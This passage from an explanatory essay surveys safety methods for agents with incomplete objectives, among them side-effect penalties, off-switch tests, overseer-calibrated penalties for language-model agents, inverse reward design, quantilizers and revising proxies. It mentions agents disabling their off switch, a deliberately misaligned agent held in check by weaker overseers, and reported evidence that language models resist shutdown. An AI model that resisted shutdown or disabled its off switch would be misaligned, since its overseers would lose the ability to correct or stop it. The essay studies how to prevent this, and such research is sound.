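| Same, compared with never acting | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Same, penalising only losses of ability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
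| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Penalising gains in ability as well as losses is meant to deter an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables its switch can do far more than one that is about to shut down, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this gain. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also deter an agent from making desirable changes.

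The successful agents had help that a real designer would lack. All the agents that passed the off-switch test had a perfect model of the results of their actions, and a version that had to learn without one failed. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each gridworld, by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Designers don't have that measure outside a gridworld. Turner and colleagues partly address this by starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful.

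Neither method would necessarily help the households on the night route. A van that wakes them at 3 a.m. leaves the firm's software just as able to reach any depot or pursue any other goal the next day. The noise would add to the penalty only if the software's description of the world recorded who was asleep. Designers can use these methods without a list of values, but they still need a description of the world, which can also leave people out.

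*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a clearer reason to keep options open: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Its method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. Designers then have to define those tasks, which is simpler than defining side effects. But a neighbour's wish to sleep isn't a task for the agent, so a list of future tasks would probably leave it out too.

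### A penalty for language-model agents

These gridworld results are now dated, and exact relative reachability isn't practical in anything much more complicated. A more recent method uses a penalty of similar form but doesn't require calculating Q-values. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each action an agent is considering and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores, and the agent takes the action for which its own score minus λ times the penalty is highest.

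After each action, λ changes by η × (ℓ − α), where η is a step size, ℓ is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 if not, and α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.95 and a safe one lowers it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when one action in 20 has a bad outcome.

Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified set of software-repair tasks. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the chosen targets in both settings. But λ responds only to harm that someone has defined as a bad outcome and recorded.

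### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure only what the agent itself could do later. *Be Considerate* rewards an agent for leaving other people able to achieve their aims. In its basic version, the agent finishes its work and the others then act. The agent's reward for finishing in state s′ is

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × γ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

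Each V is a value function giving the total reward somebody could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh the agent's reward against everyone else's prospects. The agent ignores others when α₂ is zero and ignores its own reward when α₁ is zero. In the gridworld experiments, changing these weights made the agent's behaviour range from self-centred to selfless.

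Other versions replace the average with the worst case, or count each value only up to its level at the start, so that harm lowers the reward but extra help doesn't raise it. The experiments used a workshop with a single shared key. Suppose a robot has finished with the key, and Ana and Ben need it next. At the start, each could expect 5 points. The figures are invented, and they assume that Ana's and Ben's value functions have equal probabilities and that both coefficients and γ are 1.

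| Where the key ends up | Robot | Ana | Ben | Total using the average | Total using the worst case | Total counting only harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the robot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At Ana's bench | 9 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Halfway between them | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The average sends the key to Ana, while the other two rules leave it halfway. But if the designer forgets Ben, all three send it to Ana. The method protects what others can do even if the designer can't list everything they might want, but the designer still has to list who or what those others are. *Be Considerate* would include processes such as the climate and waterways, and someone would have to decide what counts as a good outcome for a river.

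The weights can also be misleading. One version multiplies each person's expected value by that person's coefficient and rewards the agent according to the lowest result. If the values are positive, a higher coefficient makes Ben appear better off, so the rule gives him less priority.

The value functions also need a source. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) bases them on the agent's own kinds of reward, and acknowledges that it is assuming others share these. Under that assumption, a machine that does not sleep would have no reason to protect anyone's sleep. The agent could instead learn people's rewards from their behaviour, but this has the same problem as using clicks.

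### Treating the objective as a clue

A designer can also build a system to allow for the possibility that its objective is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot then encounters lava, which was not in any of the training maps.

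The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. For any candidate true reward, the probability that the designer would have written this one is proportional to

exp(k × V),

where V is how much true reward a robot following the written reward would earn in training, and k is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. With no lava in training, the written reward provides no evidence about lava, so the robot has to take seriously the possibility that lava is terrible.

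Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. A shortcut takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes eight steps.

| True value of a lava square | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 36 | 12 |

If the three values are equally likely, the shortcut has the higher average, 16 against 12, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. The robot also has to be cautious. A planner that compares worst cases takes the detour, and in the 2017 simulations cautious planners of this kind avoided lava far more reliably than planners that optimised the reward as written. But such a robot will also walk around a harmless new carpet.

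Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment. This is a serious limitation when the reward leaves out people or outcomes already present in that environment. If the parcel firm had tested its cost rule on streets full of sleeping households, the method would treat the missing noise penalty as evidence that noise didn't matter.

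The robot must also be able to tell lava from grass. Bobu and colleagues studied robots that have no feature for what a person cares about. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop, and the worried owner pushes the arm aside. If the arm's objective includes only its height above the table and the length of its path, a robot using ordinary learning will treat the push as a preference about one of those. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot first checks how well any weighting of its known features would explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot changes its objective very little. In trials with people and a real arm, this method reduced unintended learning.

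If the robot only ignores a push, the laptop is still unprotected next time. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Bobu and other colleagues, adds a way to teach the robot the feature it was missing. The person guides the arm from places where the problem is severe, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is absent, and the robot learns the feature from these movements.

This is one of the few methods that can reveal an omission nobody had thought of. However, a clumsy push is hard to distinguish from one that corrects for an unknown feature. The method also requires someone who is close enough to push the arm and allowed to do so. The laptop's owner can do this, but a villager has no comparable way to correct a navigation app.

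### Settling for a good option

Another approach is to keep the objective but limit how hard the system searches for the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, such as the choices human planners usually make, and ranks those choices by the objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each choice by how often it occurs in the base distribution.

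Suppose the base distribution gives option x a probability of p(x). Choosing only from the top fraction q can raise that probability to at most p(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm done by x, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ c(x) × p(x)/q = (1/q) × (expected harm under the base distribution).

The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the limit holds for values that nobody has listed. Suppose one in 1,000 delivery plans that human planners draw up blocks a hospital entrance, doing 100,000 euros of harm. The expected harm is then 100 euros a plan.

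| Method | Highest possible expected harm per plan (euros) |
|---|---|
| Copy the human planners | 100 |
| Choose from the cheapest 10% | 1,000 |
| Choose from the cheapest 1% | 10,000 |
| Always choose the cheapest | 100,000 |

The strength of the guarantee depends on how harmful the plans in the base distribution already are. If human planners already wake 100 households a night, choosing from the top 10 per cent could still wake as many as 1,000. A quantilizer therefore protects people much better against rare disasters than against routine harm, and most of the harm to the households, couriers and villagers in earlier examples was routine.

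Repeated choices also weaken the limit. If a system makes three choices in a row, each from the top 10 per cent, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times more likely than under the base distribution. Applying the method once to the whole plan avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers because their theorems show how badly a nearly correct objective can go wrong, but they didn't test any of these designs. A common technique with language models has a limit similar to a quantilizer's. If a model writes n answers and a program shows the one with the highest score, a harmful answer can become at most n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, because the program can only pick from what the model writes.

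In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) penalise a system for drifting from a trusted way of behaving. Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this kind, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there. They report that this worked better in four settings, including RLHF. Their method shares the quantilizer's main weakness, since staying close to current behaviour preserves whatever harm that behaviour already does.

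### Stopping in time

In the content feed example, true value rose from 16 to 20, then fell as optimisation continued. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar curve in 2023 when they optimised language models against one reward model and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. The larger model's score rose at first and then fell, while the score they were optimising kept rising.

Stopping optimisation near the point where true reward peaks would keep most of the benefit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) derives a rule that stops training before true reward can start to fall. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ. If that limit is large, training stops very early and misses improvements that would have been safe.

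Neth considers a version that needs less information. People optimise the best proxy they have until things start getting worse overall, then look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not how much of it there is. This won't necessarily find the best state, or even improve on the starting point, because things may get worse immediately.

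He thinks the approach is plausible for public policy, but that even the direction of change can be hard to see. Harm may arrive late, as it did with the spruce forests, where the success of the first crop encouraged the foresters to continue. A decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping would end a useful policy. And an institution may have legal reasons to continue even when everyone can see the damage.

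The direction of change also depends on who monitors the results. The parcel firm could follow this advice carefully and never find a reason to stop if its costs fell and its customers stayed happy.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes in their model are better if people can intervene. These results assume that the functions are smooth, that returns never increase and costs never fall as an attribute grows, and that the compactness condition from Theorem 2 still holds.

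Their simplest remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. In the content feed, this is safe but allows no improvement, because the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget of 100. Ad revenue and engagement quality can't rise unless diversity or well-being falls.

Another remedy is to let the omitted attributes change but keep revising which attributes the proxy contains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 3 that small improvements in the proxy also improve true value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most true value per unit of budget, and trades them against one another exactly as people would. At the feed's starting point, sensitivity is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two attributes. The designers' original proxy was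 therefore good at first, but it stopped being good when all four attributes reached 5 and their sensitivities became equal.

The theorem also assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources. Without this assumption, the safest policy is to switch the machine off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react.

Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each stage, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process approaches the best possible state. The content feed reaches that state in two stages if the machine finishes each stage before the designers change the objective.

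| Stage | Attributes in the proxy | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | Ad revenue, diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement quality, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. Stage 2 puts community well-being in the objective, but the designers originally left it out because it was hard to measure. Even stage 1 requires the machine to hold well-being at 7. Whoever chooses the attributes at each stage must also know how much each one contributes to true value. If people could measure all of this, Neth says, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy at all.

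The objection is decisive against the guarantee, but less so against the practice of revising objectives. Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm. Some attributes are expensive but possible to measure. The parcel firm couldn't monitor every bedroom each night, but it could survey households twice a year and change its objective if sleep had become the more urgent problem. Revision can't help with an attribute that nobody has noticed, though, and neither can using several proxies at once, which Neth also considers.

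People also have to be able to change the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the machine must not interfere. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Turner and colleagues' agent left its off switch alone, but only in a tiny world that it could predict perfectly. Neth still considers preventing interference more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state. That seems right, because engineers can test whether a machine allows shutdown without first working out everything people value.
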